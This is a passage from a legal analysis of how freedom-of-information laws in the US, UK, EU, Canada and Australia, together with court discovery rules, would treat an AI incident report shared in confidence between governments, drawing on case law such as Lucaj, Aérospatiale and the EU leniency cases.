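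Exemption 4 could protect passages of the Office's assessment that repeat the developer's secrets. But the Office's view that the developer's explanation is unconvincing, or that a fine may be justified, is a regulator's judgment and not commercial information, so it might have to be disclosed.

Under a 1987 executive order, an agency generally has to tell a company before releasing confidential commercial information that the company submitted. When the EU's AI Office sends CAISI a document about a developer, CAISI's records staff may treat the Office as the submitter and notify only the Office, even though the developer is better placed to explain the commercial harm.

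### Exemption 5 and officials' candid opinions

Exemption 5 covers "inter-agency or intra-agency memorandums or letters" that an agency would not have to give an opponent in a lawsuit. These normally include frank discussion and advice among officials before they make a decision. If an American regulator had written the Office's assessment for CAISI, most of the opinions in it would probably be exempt.

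Papers exchanged with a foreign government do not easily qualify as "inter-agency or intra-agency" papers. In *Center for International Environmental Law v. USTR* (2002), an environmental group asked for documents that the United States and Chile had exchanged during free-trade negotiations. A federal district court refused to treat the documents as inter-agency or intra-agency because Chile was not a US agency and was negotiating for itself.

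The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the same result in a case about requests to foreign police. A man whom Austria had arrested and interrogated asked for records about his case, including two requests for assistance that the US Justice Department had sent to foreign governments. The trial judge accepted that the governments' common interest made the requests "intra-agency", according to the department's summary of the ruling, *Lucaj v. FBI* (2016). The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision. It held that both the sender and the recipient of an inter-agency document must be US government authorities, according to the department's *Lucaj v. FBI* (2017). Lawfare's *Criminal Justice & the Rule of Law* explains that the court relied on FOIA's definition of "agency".

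The Sixth Circuit's reasoning seems hard to avoid, because Congress chose words that refer to US agencies. Awkwardly, this means FOIA protects discussions between two American agencies but not between American and European officials investigating the same fault, even though they may need candor just as much. Courts outside the Sixth Circuit are free to disagree, but CAISI could not count on that when promising confidentiality to the AI Office.

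CAISI might instead argue that the AI Office acted as its consultant. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 5* notes that some federal appeals courts, but not all, treat papers from outside consultants as intra-agency. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected this argument for Native American tribes that had advised the government on water allocation, because the tribes were advancing their own claims to the water. The AI Office has its own investigation and its own law to enforce, so it is unlikely to count as a consultant. A British scientist whom CAISI asked to check the design of a test would be more likely to qualify.

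Exemption 5 can still protect CAISI's internal memo about the Office's documents, particularly its recommendations. CAISI would usually have to release the factual parts unless another exemption covered them. An email repeating the same recommendations to the Office could lose the protection because it would go outside US agencies. CAISI officials who discuss the developer frankly with the Office therefore risk exposing their own views as well as the Office's.

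Classification can protect a document from disclosure even if Exemption 5 does not cover it. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit let US trade officials withhold a classified paper that they had shared with other countries while negotiating a free-trade area for the Americas. The Center for International Environmental Law had brought that case too, but this time the government relied on Exemption 1.

### How the government has handled requests for AI testing records

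A current lawsuit shows which exemptions the US government uses for AI testing records, though none of the disputed records is known to come from a foreign government. The records concern a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The White House completed the framework in August 2026, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it was still unpublished.

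Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework on August 7 and sued on September 1. The defendants include the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices, according to the group's own account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

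The main documents stayed secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the administration had declined to produce them despite an agreement in September with Protect Democracy. The government had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Its index of the records shows how it combined the exemptions:

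| Records | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated July 31 | 7 pages | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 pages | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model | 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act for Exemption 3. For Exemption 4, it said the names of the trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists. It also said in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

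A court might not accept all of the government's reasons for withholding the records. The 28 messages were mostly emails to private companies, so a judge could ask when officials classified them and whether the recipients had clearances. If officials also gave the framework to the companies, Protect Democracy could argue that it was no longer an internal paper under Exemption 5. The government might reply that national security alone justifies withholding it.

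The case suggests that federal officials are willing to classify information about AI testing. It is weaker evidence of what CAISI would do with a foreign incident report. The letter came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that works on national security, and the companies supplied their customer lists directly. CAISI would be handling a European document about a commercial product, and might want to share that document with hospitals and banks.

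### The likely result for each document

The journalist would probably obtain the fact sheet but be denied most of the causal analysis. Access to the Office's assessment would depend heavily on whether US officials had properly classified it. The table assumes that CAISI promised confidentiality for the causal analysis and the assessment, and that no new statute protects them. The last two rows cover records that CAISI would create after receiving the Office's documents.

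| Document | Exemption | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Fact sheet | 4 for any remaining commercial secrets; 6 for names | Mostly released |
| Causal analysis: training and testing methods | 4 | Withheld |
| Causal analysis: log extracts and open weaknesses | 4 for commercial details; 6 for personal data; 1 if properly classified | Mostly withheld, but a court could order partial release |
| Causal analysis: admissions about management failures | 4 only if the admissions are themselves commercial; 1 if properly classified | Uncertain |
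| AI Office's assessment: opinions and possible penalty | 1 if properly classified; 5 probably fails | Probably released if unclassified; probably withheld if properly classified |
| CAISI's internal memo about the documents | 5 for advice and opinions; 4 for the developer's secrets | Advice withheld, some facts released |
| CAISI's emails to the AI Office | 4 for the developer's secrets; 1 if properly classified; 5 probably fails | CAISI's unclassified opinions probably released |

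## Public-records laws in the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada and Australia

The UK, Canada and Australia each exempt information that another government supplied in confidence, without requiring officials to prove that releasing it would do harm. The EU gives comparable protection only to classified documents. For an unclassified foreign document, the European Commission must explain what damage disclosure would cause. Canada protects information from other governments most strongly, while the UK can still release it in the public interest.

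To compare the four regimes, suppose the AI Office also sends its three documents to the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. The journalist requests copies in London, Ottawa and Canberra, and the originals from the Commission in Brussels.

### The United Kingdom

#### Foreign confidences and harm to relations

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Anyone in any country can make a request. The department normally has 20 working days to answer, but it may take more time if it needs to weigh the public interest.

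Section 27 of the Act contains two exemptions. Section 27(1) applies if disclosure would, or would be likely to, damage the UK's relations with another state or an international organisation, or its interests abroad. Section 27(2) is a class exemption for confidential information that the UK obtained from another state or an international organisation, so an official who relies on it does not have to predict any damage.

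The EU counts as an international organisation, according to *Section 27*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act. Documents from the AI Office therefore qualify if they are confidential. Under section 27(3), they are confidential while the terms on which they were shared require secrecy, or while the circumstances make it reasonable for the sender to expect it. A non-binding MOU or a covering letter can be enough to meet that test.

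The ICO advises officials to consult the source when they are unsure. It also warns that information already in the public domain is unlikely to be confidential, unless the requested document adds detail or confirms an unreliable leak. If the developer publishes a short account of the incident, the institute could still argue that the full causal analysis is confidential.

Section 27(2) covers British officials' own writing only where it records what the other government told them. If the institute's researchers write a memo about the causal analysis, the government needs another exemption to withhold their own conclusions. Section 36 protects the "free and frank exchange of views" if a minister reasonably believes that disclosure would be likely to inhibit it. The wording does not require both participants to be British, so it could cover the institute's emails to the AI Office. The US exemption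 for internal discussions probably would not cover such emails.

#### The Saudi memoranda

The leading case on section 27 concerned arms sales. The Campaign Against Arms Trade, a pressure group, asked the Ministry of Defence for memoranda of understanding between the UK and Saudi Arabia. The ministry refused, and in 2008 a tribunal upheld the refusal.

The tribunal held that harm under section 27(1) can be real even if nobody can measure it or predict how the other government will react. It was enough that disclosure would expose British interests to the risk of an adverse reaction. Disclosure can also cause harm by making relations more difficult or by requiring diplomatic work to limit the damage.

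The tribunal judged confidentiality under section 27(2) by Saudi expectations and customs, and would not impose British ideas about transparency on another state. By that reasoning, the same warning about an AI agent could be confidential if it came from a secretive government but not if it came from a more open one. The EU has its own public-records law, so British officials could not just assume that it expected secrecy, but Article 78 of the AI Act would be good evidence that it expected the causal analysis to be kept confidential.

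#### The public interest test

Both exemptions are subject to a public interest test. The department can refuse only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure, so it must release the information if the two are equal.

The journalist could argue that British companies use the same agent and need to know what it did. The ICO says disclosure can be favoured when the information affects public health and safety. But it also recognises an inherent public interest in keeping confidences, because other governments may stop sending information to the UK if it discloses what they share. It rejects arguments based on how disclosure would benefit people in another country, since the Act exists to make British authorities accountable. The journalist therefore has a weaker argument for disclosing the AI Office's views on a penalty, which mainly show how the Commission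 works.

Tribunals have often ruled in favour of secrecy, even on grave subjects. In 2017 one considered reports written by a British defence attaché during the last months of Sri Lanka's civil war. It called the public interest in disclosure "substantial" but found that the need for confidential channels clearly outweighed it. The case concerned harm under section 27(1) from releasing Britain's own reports.

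The First-tier Tribunal reached the same result in an AI policy case in April 2026, *Peter Stead v Information Commissioner*. A requester had asked for papers about an abandoned plan to let AI developers mine copyrighted works without permission. The Intellectual Property Office released most of what it held but withheld two documents about meetings with other countries or international organisations. The tribunal upheld that decision under section 27(1). It gave weight to the office's evidence because officials know more than judges about diplomatic consequences.

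Two of the tribunal's reasons bear on incident reports. It thought disclosure would have mattered more while the plan was still live, because public scrutiny could then have changed the outcome. A journalist asking about an AI agent that companies still use could argue this more strongly. The tribunal also feared that other countries would release British information in return, and the institute could cite the same risk if it regularly sends its own findings to Brussels. But the withheld papers concerned trade negotiations, which governments almost always conduct in secret, and that tradition gives less support for withholding a safety warning.

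#### When another country releases first

In the First-tier Tribunal case *Simon Curtin v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), Curtin had asked the Ministry of Defence what British officials said about unidentified aerial phenomena at a 2023 Pentagon meeting of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The ministry refused, but US officials had already released the meeting's agenda under their own records law, which complicated the refusal.

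The ministry first told Curtin that it could confirm it held some information because of the US release, though the contents remained exempt. It later went back to refusing to confirm or deny anything. The First-tier Tribunal accepted the refusal in February 2026, but under section 23 of the Act, which covers information supplied by or relating to the intelligence agencies and certain other security bodies. Section 27 also lets officials refuse to confirm that they hold a document, but the UK institute would struggle to justify such a refusal if CAISI had already published the AI Office's fact sheet and its distribution list.

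Section 23 gives stronger protection than section 27 because it has neither a harm test nor a public interest test. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, which section 23 names. If the AI Office sent the causal analysis to the centre and the centre passed it to the institute, the institute could probably withhold it under section 23 alone.

#### A report that comes straight from the developer

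Section 27(2) does not apply to a report the developer sends directly to the institute, because a company is not a state. The institute would have to rely mainly on sections 41 and 43.

Section 41 applies if the institute obtained the information from someone else and publishing it would be a breach of confidence for which somebody could sue. It has no public interest test of its own, but a court deciding whether a breach is actionable would consider whether the public interest justified it. Under section 41 the requester needs a public interest strong enough to justify breaking a confidence, whereas under section 27 the department has to justify secrecy.

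Section 43 covers trade secrets, as well as information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. Both parts are subject to a public interest test. As with the US exemption for commercial information, a developer's account of its training methods is more likely to qualify than an admission about its managers.

Both sections can also protect the copy that comes through the AI Office. Section 41 covers a breach of confidence actionable by "that or any other person", which could include the developer. A report sent through a foreign government therefore usually has one more protection in the UK than a report sent directly.

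A separate exemption, section 31, covers descriptions of weaknesses that attackers could still exploit, whoever sent them. It applies to information whose release would be likely to prejudice the prevention of crime, and British authorities regularly use it to withhold details of computer security. The exemption is subject to a public interest test, but few people would benefit from the publication of instructions for an attack before the developer has fixed the fault.

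#### A report from the State of California

It is unclear whether California, as a US state, counts as a "State" under section 27. If the governor's office sent an incident report to the UK institute in confidence, an official would have to decide this before relying on section 27(2).

The wording favours protection because references to a state other than the UK include "any territory outside the United Kingdom", and California is plainly such a territory. The ICO reads the phrase widely enough to include other countries' overseas territories and Antarctica.

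There is also a reasonable argument that California falls outside the definition. The ICO explains "territory" by referring to places that are not recognised states but may be the subject of international law or international agreements. California is part of a recognised state, and the federal government conducts its foreign relations. The *Freedom of Information Act 2000 Explanatory Notes* (2000) describe the definition as including a state's government and any organ of it, and California's government is not an organ of the federal government.

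The literal reading is probably better, because Parliament wrote "any territory" without an exception for parts of a federation. The institute could also argue under section 27(1) that disclosure would harm relations with the United States, or use section 41, which covers information obtained from "any other person". The question is more likely to arise with New York, whose law on sending reports abroad is less restrictive than California's. It would not arise if CAISI passed on the report, because CAISI is part of the US federal government.

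### The European Union

#### Documents received from other countries

Regulation 1049/2001 gives access to documents that the EU institutions hold, including those they receive from outsiders. It treats foreign countries as "third parties", according to the text set out in the European Court of Justice's *Kingdom of Sweden v. Commission of the European Communities and Others*. Before the regulation, the Commission had to send requesters to a document's author. That rule, which the EU has since abolished, worked as a form of originator control.

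Under Article 4(4), the Commission must now consult the third party about whether an exception applies, unless the answer is clear. If CAISI sent the AI Office a report, the Office would normally have to ask for CAISI's views before releasing it, but the Commission would make the decision. EU member states have a somewhat stronger position because Article 4(5) lets them ask the Commission not to release their documents without their agreement. However, the court held in the Swedish case in 2007 that they must base any objection on the regulation's own exceptions.

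#### International relations

Article 4(1)(a) requires the Commission to refuse access if disclosure "would undermine" the public interest in international relations, public security or defence. Once the Commission has shown this harm, no public interest can override the exception. By contrast, UK law exempts confidential information obtained from abroad without requiring proof of harm, but then applies a public interest test.

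In *Council v In 't Veld* (2014), the Court of Justice considered how much explanation the harm test requires. Sophie in 't Veld, a member of the European Parliament, had asked to see a legal opinion about planned talks with the United States on sharing bank data to trace terrorist funding. The Council released only part of it. A lower court accepted that passages on the content of the planned agreement could stay secret, but found that the Council had not justified withholding the discussion of the agreement's legal basis under EU law.

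The Court of Justice dismissed the Council's appeal. An institution must explain how disclosure could "specifically and actually" undermine the interest it wants to protect, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. The Commission therefore could not withhold a warning from CAISI merely because it came from the US government. A letter from CAISI explaining why a release would lead it to send fewer warnings would be much better evidence of such a risk.

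EU judges still leave the institutions a good deal of freedom in applying this exception. A ruling in Statewatch's *Case Law Summary* limits their review to whether the institution followed procedure, gave reasons and got the facts right, and whether it made a manifest error or misused its powers. They would therefore probably uphold a refusal that gives a specific and plausible reason.

#### Classified documents

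Article 9 gives originators a veto only over "sensitive" documents. These are classified "confidential" or higher under official security rules and protect essential interests such as public security or defence. The EU needs the originator's consent to release such a document or list it in a public register.

The ruling on limited review came from a case brought by José María Sison, whom the EU had placed on a terrorism sanctions list. He had asked for the documents behind that decision and the names of the countries that had supplied them. In 2007 the Court of Justice held that Article 9 allowed the Council to withhold even the names.

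An ordinary AI incident report would not qualify for the veto under Article 9. Marking a causal analysis "confidential" does not classify it, and Article 9 does not cover the EU's lowest classification, "restricted". To gain the veto, CAISI would have to get its report classified above "restricted".

#### Commercial interests and investigations

Article 4(2) protects commercial interests and the purpose of investigations, among other things, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. It would be the main protection for the originals of the AI Office's three documents, since the Office wrote two of them and the developer wrote the third. The Commission would have to read it together with the AI Act's confidentiality rules.

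Companies cannot rely on a general claim that regulatory files are secret. PTC Therapeutics, a drug company, had given the European Medicines Agency (EMA) a clinical study report on a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease. Another company requested the report, and the EMA decided in 2015 to release it with some passages removed. PTC sued to stop the release.

In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the Court of Justice ruled for the agency. It held that institutions may, but need not, presume that certain kinds of documents are confidential, and that the EMA had properly examined the report itself. PTC needed to explain how releasing particular passages would harm it. An AI developer would likewise need to show the Commission which parts of its causal analysis a competitor could use.

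The Office's assessment is better protected while the investigation is open. EU courts let the Commission presume that disclosing its files on open competition cases would harm the investigation, and the Commission would probably ask for the same treatment under the AI Act. Once the investigation ends, the Commission could rely on Article 4(3), which protects opinions "for internal use" if disclosure would seriously undermine decision-making. The journalist might answer that an opinion the Office had sent to the British, Canadian and Australian governments was no longer internal, so sharing the assessment could weaken its protection under EU law as well as expose it to disclosure abroad.

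### Canada

Under section 13 of Canada's *Access to Information Act* (Department of Justice Canada, 1985, version current to December 2024), the head of an institution "shall refuse to disclose" any requested record containing information obtained in confidence from a foreign state or an international organisation of states. The section has no harm test or public interest test.

An institution may release the information only if the originator consents or makes it public, so publication by the developer is not enough. If the company put its causal analysis on its own website, the journalist could read it there, but the Canadian institute would still have to withhold the AI Office's copy until the Office agreed to its release or published it too.

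Section 13 does not say whether Canadian officials must ask for consent. In *Ruby* (2000), the Federal Court of Appeal interpreted a nearly identical section of the Privacy Act as requiring reasonable efforts to seek it. The journalist could therefore expect the institute at least to write to the AI Office, which might well agree to the fact sheet's release.

The section applies to records that people request under the Act, so it does not by itself stop the Canadian government from choosing to warn banks about stray credentials, though the terms on which the Office sent the information might. Only citizens, permanent residents and people or companies present in Canada can make requests, which is a narrower right than in the UK. A journalist in London without that status would need someone in Canada to apply.

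The Act gives less certain protection to a report that comes directly from a developer. Section 20 protects companies' trade secrets and confidential technical information, but officials may disclose the technical information, though not trade secrets, if the benefit to public health, public safety or the environment clearly outweighs the harm to the company. The same technical explanation could therefore face a public interest test if the developer sent it, but not if the AI Office did.

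California's position is weaker in Canada than in the UK. Section 13 separately lists Canadian provinces, municipalities and Indigenous governments among those it protects, but it lists no regional governments abroad and lacks the British wording about territories. If a court decided that "foreign state" meant only a country, the institute would have to rely on section 15, which requires likely injury to international affairs, or on the protections for companies.

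### Australia

Like the British section, section 33 of Australia's *Freedom of Information Act 1982* has two grounds for withholding information. Section 33(a) applies if disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage Australia's security, defence or international relations. Section 33(b) covers anything that a foreign government, one of its authorities or an international organisation communicated in confidence. Neither ground is subject to a public interest test.

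The confidence need not be formal, and a general understanding between two agencies is enough, according to *Part 5 exemptions*, guidelines from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner. Officials consider how the parties treated the communication when it took place, so section 33(b) can still apply after the information is no longer secret. In the UK, by contrast, confidentiality lasts only while the originator can reasonably expect it.

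Australian agencies may still release an exempt document if no other law forbids it, and the OAIC encourages them to consider it. This matters most for old reports. Five years after the developer fixed the fault, for example, an Australian official could decide to publish the causal analysis, while a Canadian official could do so only if the AI Office consented or had already published it.

An Australian agency can take 30 extra days to consult the foreign government, but the agency makes the final decision. The OAIC warns officials not to suggest an exemption and then simply accept the foreign government's agreement. The foreign government has to explain the expected damage from its own point of view. The agency must also check for itself that the sender communicated the information in confidence, because a "confidential" marking is not conclusive.

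If the AI Office had not sent a document in confidence, the Australian institute would need to show damage under section 33(a). Records of routine contact between regulators may not meet that test. In the OAIC's example, releasing ordinary business communications between health regulators would not destroy trust merely by revealing that they had consulted each other. Emails arranging a call between two AI institutes are similar.

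Reports sent directly by developers can come under sections 45 and 47, which cover material obtained in confidence and commercially valuable information. Neither section has a public interest test, so the sender's identity makes less difference than in Canada. The Senate dropped a bill to amend the law from its agenda on March 5, 2026, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025).

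### Appeals

In the UK, a dissatisfied requester can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which can examine the documents in private and make its own findings. Only the requester and the public authority can appeal the Commissioner's decision, so a developer or a foreign government would have to ask to join the case or challenge the release in another court.

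The Commission first reconsiders its refusal. The requester can then go to the EU's General Court or to the European Ombudsman, whose recommendations are not binding. A company can also sue to prevent disclosure. PTC did so, and a judge suspended the release of its report while the General Court heard the case. A foreign government might also be able to sue, since the Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that Venezuela could challenge EU sanctions that directly affected it.

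Canada's Information Commissioner can order an institution to release a record, and the Federal Court can decide the matter afresh. A company can ask the court to block the release of its commercial information. But if a record falls under section 13 and the originator has neither consented to its release nor published it, the court cannot order disclosure on public interest grounds.

In Australia, requesters can seek review by the Information Commissioner and then by the Administrative Review Tribunal. Neither can order the release of a document it finds exempt. The agency may still publish the document, but requesters can only ask it to.

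### How the four regimes compare

| Question | United Kingdom | European Union | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an exemption for foreign confidences? | Yes, section 27(2) | Only for classified documents, Article 9 | Yes, section 13 | Yes, section 33(b) |
| Must officials show harm to use it? | No | Yes, if the document is unclassified | No | No |
| Can the public interest override it? | Yes | Not for international relations; yes for commercial interests and investigations | No | No |
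| Do officials consult the originator? | Recommended if they are in doubt | Required unless the answer is clear | Release needs its consent or prior publication | Optional, with 30 extra days |
| Who decides on appeal? | Information Commissioner, then First-tier Tribunal | The Commission again, then the General Court | Information Commissioner, then Federal Court | Information Commissioner, then Administrative Review Tribunal |

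In the hypothetical case, the AI Office sent the causal analysis and its own assessment in confidence but sent the fact sheet without that condition. The EU column covers the originals in Brussels.

| Document | United Kingdom | European Union | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact sheet | Mostly released | Mostly released | Mostly released | Mostly released |
| Causal analysis | Mostly withheld, though the public interest could favour releasing some admissions | Withheld where the developer or the Office shows specific harm | Withheld | Withheld unless the agency chooses to release it |
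| AI Office's assessment | Probably withheld during the investigation, less certain afterwards | Probably withheld during the investigation, less certain afterwards | Withheld | Withheld unless the agency chooses to release it |

The UK gives the assessment the weakest protection of the three recipients. Section 31 protects regulatory investigations by British authorities but not the AI Office's, and most of the opinions in the assessment are not trade secrets. The institute would depend largely on section 27, and the balance of public interest could change once the Office had imposed a penalty or closed the case. Even so, an unclassified copy would be safer with the institute than at CAISI, because US law has no equivalent of section 27(2).

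The EU offers the weakest protection of the four for a report sent the other way, from CAISI or the UK institute to Brussels. Its officials would have to show specific harm to keep an unclassified report secret, even if the sender had clearly asked for confidentiality. A foreign official's opinions about a developer would be most at risk of disclosure, especially if the sender gave no reasons of its own for secrecy when the Commission consulted it.

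A release in one jurisdiction also affects the others. If the Commission gave the journalist its assessment, the UK institute could hardly still claim that its copy was confidential, and Canadian officials would no longer have to refuse. Australian officials could still treat their copy as exempt, but they would have little reason to withhold what the journalist already had.

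## When courts order disclosure of information given to a foreign government

A plaintiff can often obtain documents that a journalist cannot. In the hypothetical case, the company whose systems the agent entered has a good chance of getting the causal analysis from the developer, whether it sues in the United States or in England. A government's copy would be harder to get, and the AI Office's own assessment harder still. But a court could still order disclosure of any of the three documents, even if governments have promised each other confidentiality.

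### Why a records exemption does not stop a court

Courts apply a different test to documents sought in a lawsuit than to those requested under a public records law. Under a records law, officials must release any document the law covers to anyone who asks, whatever the reason. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff has to show that the document is relevant to a real dispute, and the judge can limit who reads it. In *Friedman v. Bache Halsey Stuart Shields* (1984), the D.C. Circuit held that a FOIA exemption does not automatically create a privilege, which is a legal right to withhold evidence from a lawsuit.

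Some statutes protect information from both public records requests and discovery in lawsuits. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that the confidentiality rules for census data did so. Congress has passed nothing similar for AI incident reports, and even the SEC's protection for foreign records gives way to some court orders. England also treats the two kinds of disclosure separately. The Freedom of Information Act governs requests from the public, while judges decide on disclosure in lawsuits under other rules.

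A document disclosed under a court order usually reaches fewer people than one released to a journalist. American judges issue protective orders that restrict a document to certain readers, and English judges set up "confidentiality rings" of lawyers and experts. These measures may be enough to protect a description of an unfixed weakness while the parties prepare their cases, but they are less reliable at trial, because evidence used in open court normally becomes public.

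The plaintiff can seek the causal analysis from the developer that wrote it or from a government that holds a copy. The choice matters because a government has privileges and procedural defences that a company lacks.

### Documents held by the company

#### The five comity factors

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Société Nat. Ind. Aéro. v. U. S. Dist. Court* (1987), usually called *Aérospatiale*. It arose from the 1980 crash of a French-built light aircraft in Iowa, which injured the pilot and a passenger. The plaintiffs asked the manufacturers, which the French state owned, for design documents. The manufacturers replied that the plaintiffs should use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on gathering evidence abroad. They also cited a French "blocking statute" that forbade anyone to hand over commercial or technical documents for use in foreign lawsuits.

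The U.S. Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that a blocking statute does not take away an American judge's power to order disclosure, even if obeying the order breaks the foreign law. But it told judges to show "due respect" for a foreign state's interests. It took five relevant factors from a draft restatement of US foreign relations law:

- **Importance to the lawsuit.** An admission that managers ignored a warning could decide a negligence claim. A covering email to the AI Office would hardly matter.
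- **Specificity of the request.** A judge can more easily justify an order for one named report than for everything the developer ever sent a regulator.
- **Origin in the United States.** An American developer probably wrote its causal analysis at home, even if it wrote it for Brussels.
- **Other means of getting the information.** A plaintiff who can get the same facts from the developer's logs and internal emails has less need of the report.
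- **National interests.** The judge asks whether refusing the request would undermine important US interests, and whether granting it would undermine important interests of the state where the information is.

Courts have called the last factor the most important, according to *U.S. Discovery of European Union and U.S. Leniency Applications* (Miller, Nordlander and Owens, 2010). Some courts, including the federal appeals court in New York, also consider the hardship to a company subject to conflicting laws and whether the company has acted in good faith.

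Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for four of the nine justices, wanted judges to try the treaty first in most cases. He warned that judges who weigh American interests against foreign ones will tend to favour the American ones, and that they often know little about foreign legal systems. Both problems would arise with an AI incident report. The judge would hear at length about the plaintiff's needs but might learn of the AI Office's needs only from a letter.

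Article 78 of the AI Act would not help the developer much, because it restricts authorities and others who apply the Act and does not forbid a company to hand over its own analysis. A Chinese developer would have a stronger argument, because Article 36 of China's Data Security Law does restrict companies, but an American judge could still order disclosure. In *Richmark v. Timber Falling Consultants* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld sanctions against a Chinese company that had refused to disclose information because of China's secrecy laws.

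#### Requests for documents given to the European Commission

The best evidence on how judges use these factors comes from competition law. A company that confesses to taking part in a cartel can avoid or reduce its fine under the Commission's leniency programme. Like an AI developer reporting an incident, it tells a regulator about its own failings and worries that a plaintiff will read the account.

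In *In re Vitamins Antitrust Litigation* (2002), the plaintiffs asked members of an alleged cartel for their submissions to six foreign competition authorities. The European Commission wrote to the court that disclosure could seriously undermine its procedures, but the court ordered the companies to produce the documents. Hausfeld's *The role of comity in antitrust discovery* explains that the court's adviser found that the companies had submitted the documents voluntarily and had not shown that any authority expressly promised to keep them secret. The American interest in open discovery and in enforcing competition law outweighed the Commission's concerns.

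The Commission then asked the court to reconsider, claiming the privilege that protects law enforcement investigations. It failed again, partly because the court found no support for letting a government claim that privilege over documents held by someone else. By that reasoning, the AI Office could not claim the privilege for a causal analysis that the plaintiff demanded from the developer.

Five years later a California judge refused a similar request. In *In Re Rubber Chemicals Antitrust Litigation* (Zimmerman, 2007), Kumho, a Korean manufacturer, claimed that Flexsys had conspired to keep it out of the American market. Flexsys's European affiliate had confessed to the Commission and asked for immunity from fines, and Kumho wanted the correspondence between the affiliate and the Commission. Flexsys had already handed over its business records and its documents from the American and Canadian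 investigations.

The only factor in Kumho's favour was that its request was specific. The Commission had published a 106-page decision covering much of the same material, and the correspondence concerned a European investigation. The Commission argued that disclosure would discourage companies from confessing in future. The judge also read the documents in private and found no reference to Kumho or to keeping anyone out of the American market. In *Vitamins*, by contrast, the court had found that some of the information came from the United States and that the plaintiffs could not get it elsewhere.

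The plaintiffs in *In re Payment Card Interchange Fee* (2010) sought two items that the European Commission itself had made, a statement of objections setting out its case against Visa and a recording of a hearing for MasterCard. A magistrate judge ordered the companies to produce both. Cleary Gottlieb, which represented the Commission, reports in *US Court Rules That Confidential European Commission Documents Are Not Discoverable* (2010) that Judge John Gleeson reversed the order after the Commission objected.

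Gleeson accepted that confidentiality encourages outsiders to cooperate with the Commission. He also thought it wrong to make the Commission turn over "the fruits of its own labors" for an American lawsuit. But he still let the plaintiffs demand the companies' existing business documents, including those the Commission had seen.

| Case | Documents sought | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
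| *Vitamins*, 2002 | Companies' submissions to six foreign authorities | Ordered | Voluntary submissions with no express guarantee of secrecy |
| *Methionine*, 2002 | A company's leniency statement to the Commission | Refused | The plaintiffs had an edited copy and could question witnesses |
| *Rubber Chemicals*, 2007 | Leniency correspondence with the Commission | Refused | Little relevance to the US claim, and a strong objection from the Commission |
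| *Flat Glass*, 2009 | The Commission's statement of objections and papers from its file | Ordered, then replaced by an agreed order close to what the Commission wanted | The Commission joined the case after losing |
| *Air Cargo*, 2010 | A defendant's documents that the US Justice Department had obtained from France | Ordered | France had authorised disclosure to the department |
| *Payment Card*, 2010 | A statement of objections and a hearing recording | Refused | The Commission had made them for its own investigation |
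| *Flat Panel*, 2011 | Hitachi's exchanges with the Commission and documents it gave Japan's authority | Refused | Both authorities objected while investigations were open |
| *FTC v. Qualcomm*, 2017 | Other companies' answers to the Commission and Korea's authority | Ordered | A US agency already held the same documents |

These are trial-court decisions, so they do not bind other judges. Grasso (2008) warned in *The E.U. Leniency Program and U.S. Civil Discovery Rules* that inconsistent rulings might discourage companies from confessing. Miller and colleagues, whose firm represented the Commission in *Flat Glass*, saw growing support for confidentiality. But Hausfeld, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, thinks courts are likely to refuse discovery only if the foreign authority objects and can cite a law or an express assurance of secrecy.

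The AI Office could meet Hausfeld's conditions by citing Article 78. Its argument about deterrence would be weaker than in a cartel case, however, because companies choose whether to seek leniency, while Article 55 requires AI developers to report. The Office would have to argue that disclosure would lead developers to write vaguer reports, which is plausible but harder to prove than a fall in confessions.

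The kind of document also affects whether a court will order disclosure. Logs resemble the business records that courts routinely order companies to produce, because the developer would have kept them even if it had never reported the incident. The causal analysis is more like a leniency statement if the developer wrote it only for the Office. But if engineers wrote it to fix the agent and the developer later attached it to a report, the plaintiff can argue that it is an ordinary internal document.

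#### When an American agency already has a copy

In *Air Cargo* and *Qualcomm*, giving documents to an American agency made them easier for litigants to obtain. *Air Cargo* is the closer comparison because a government had allowed the transfer. If the AI Office sends the causal analysis to CAISI, a plaintiff seeking it from the developer can argue that the Office has already accepted its disclosure in the United States. The Office could reply that it agreed to only one use by one agency, and written limits on that use would strengthen that reply.

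In *FTC v. Qualcomm*, the FTC sued Qualcomm, a chip company, for monopolising a market. Qualcomm asked the FTC for documents that other companies had supplied both to the FTC and to the European and Korean authorities. Both foreign authorities objected, and the FTC argued that the court had to consider their objections. The judge doubted that the comity test applied to documents already in the United States. He found the Commission's concerns valid but "not backed up by a persuasive legal argument", as quoted in Freshfields' *Document disclosure in international antitrust investigations*.

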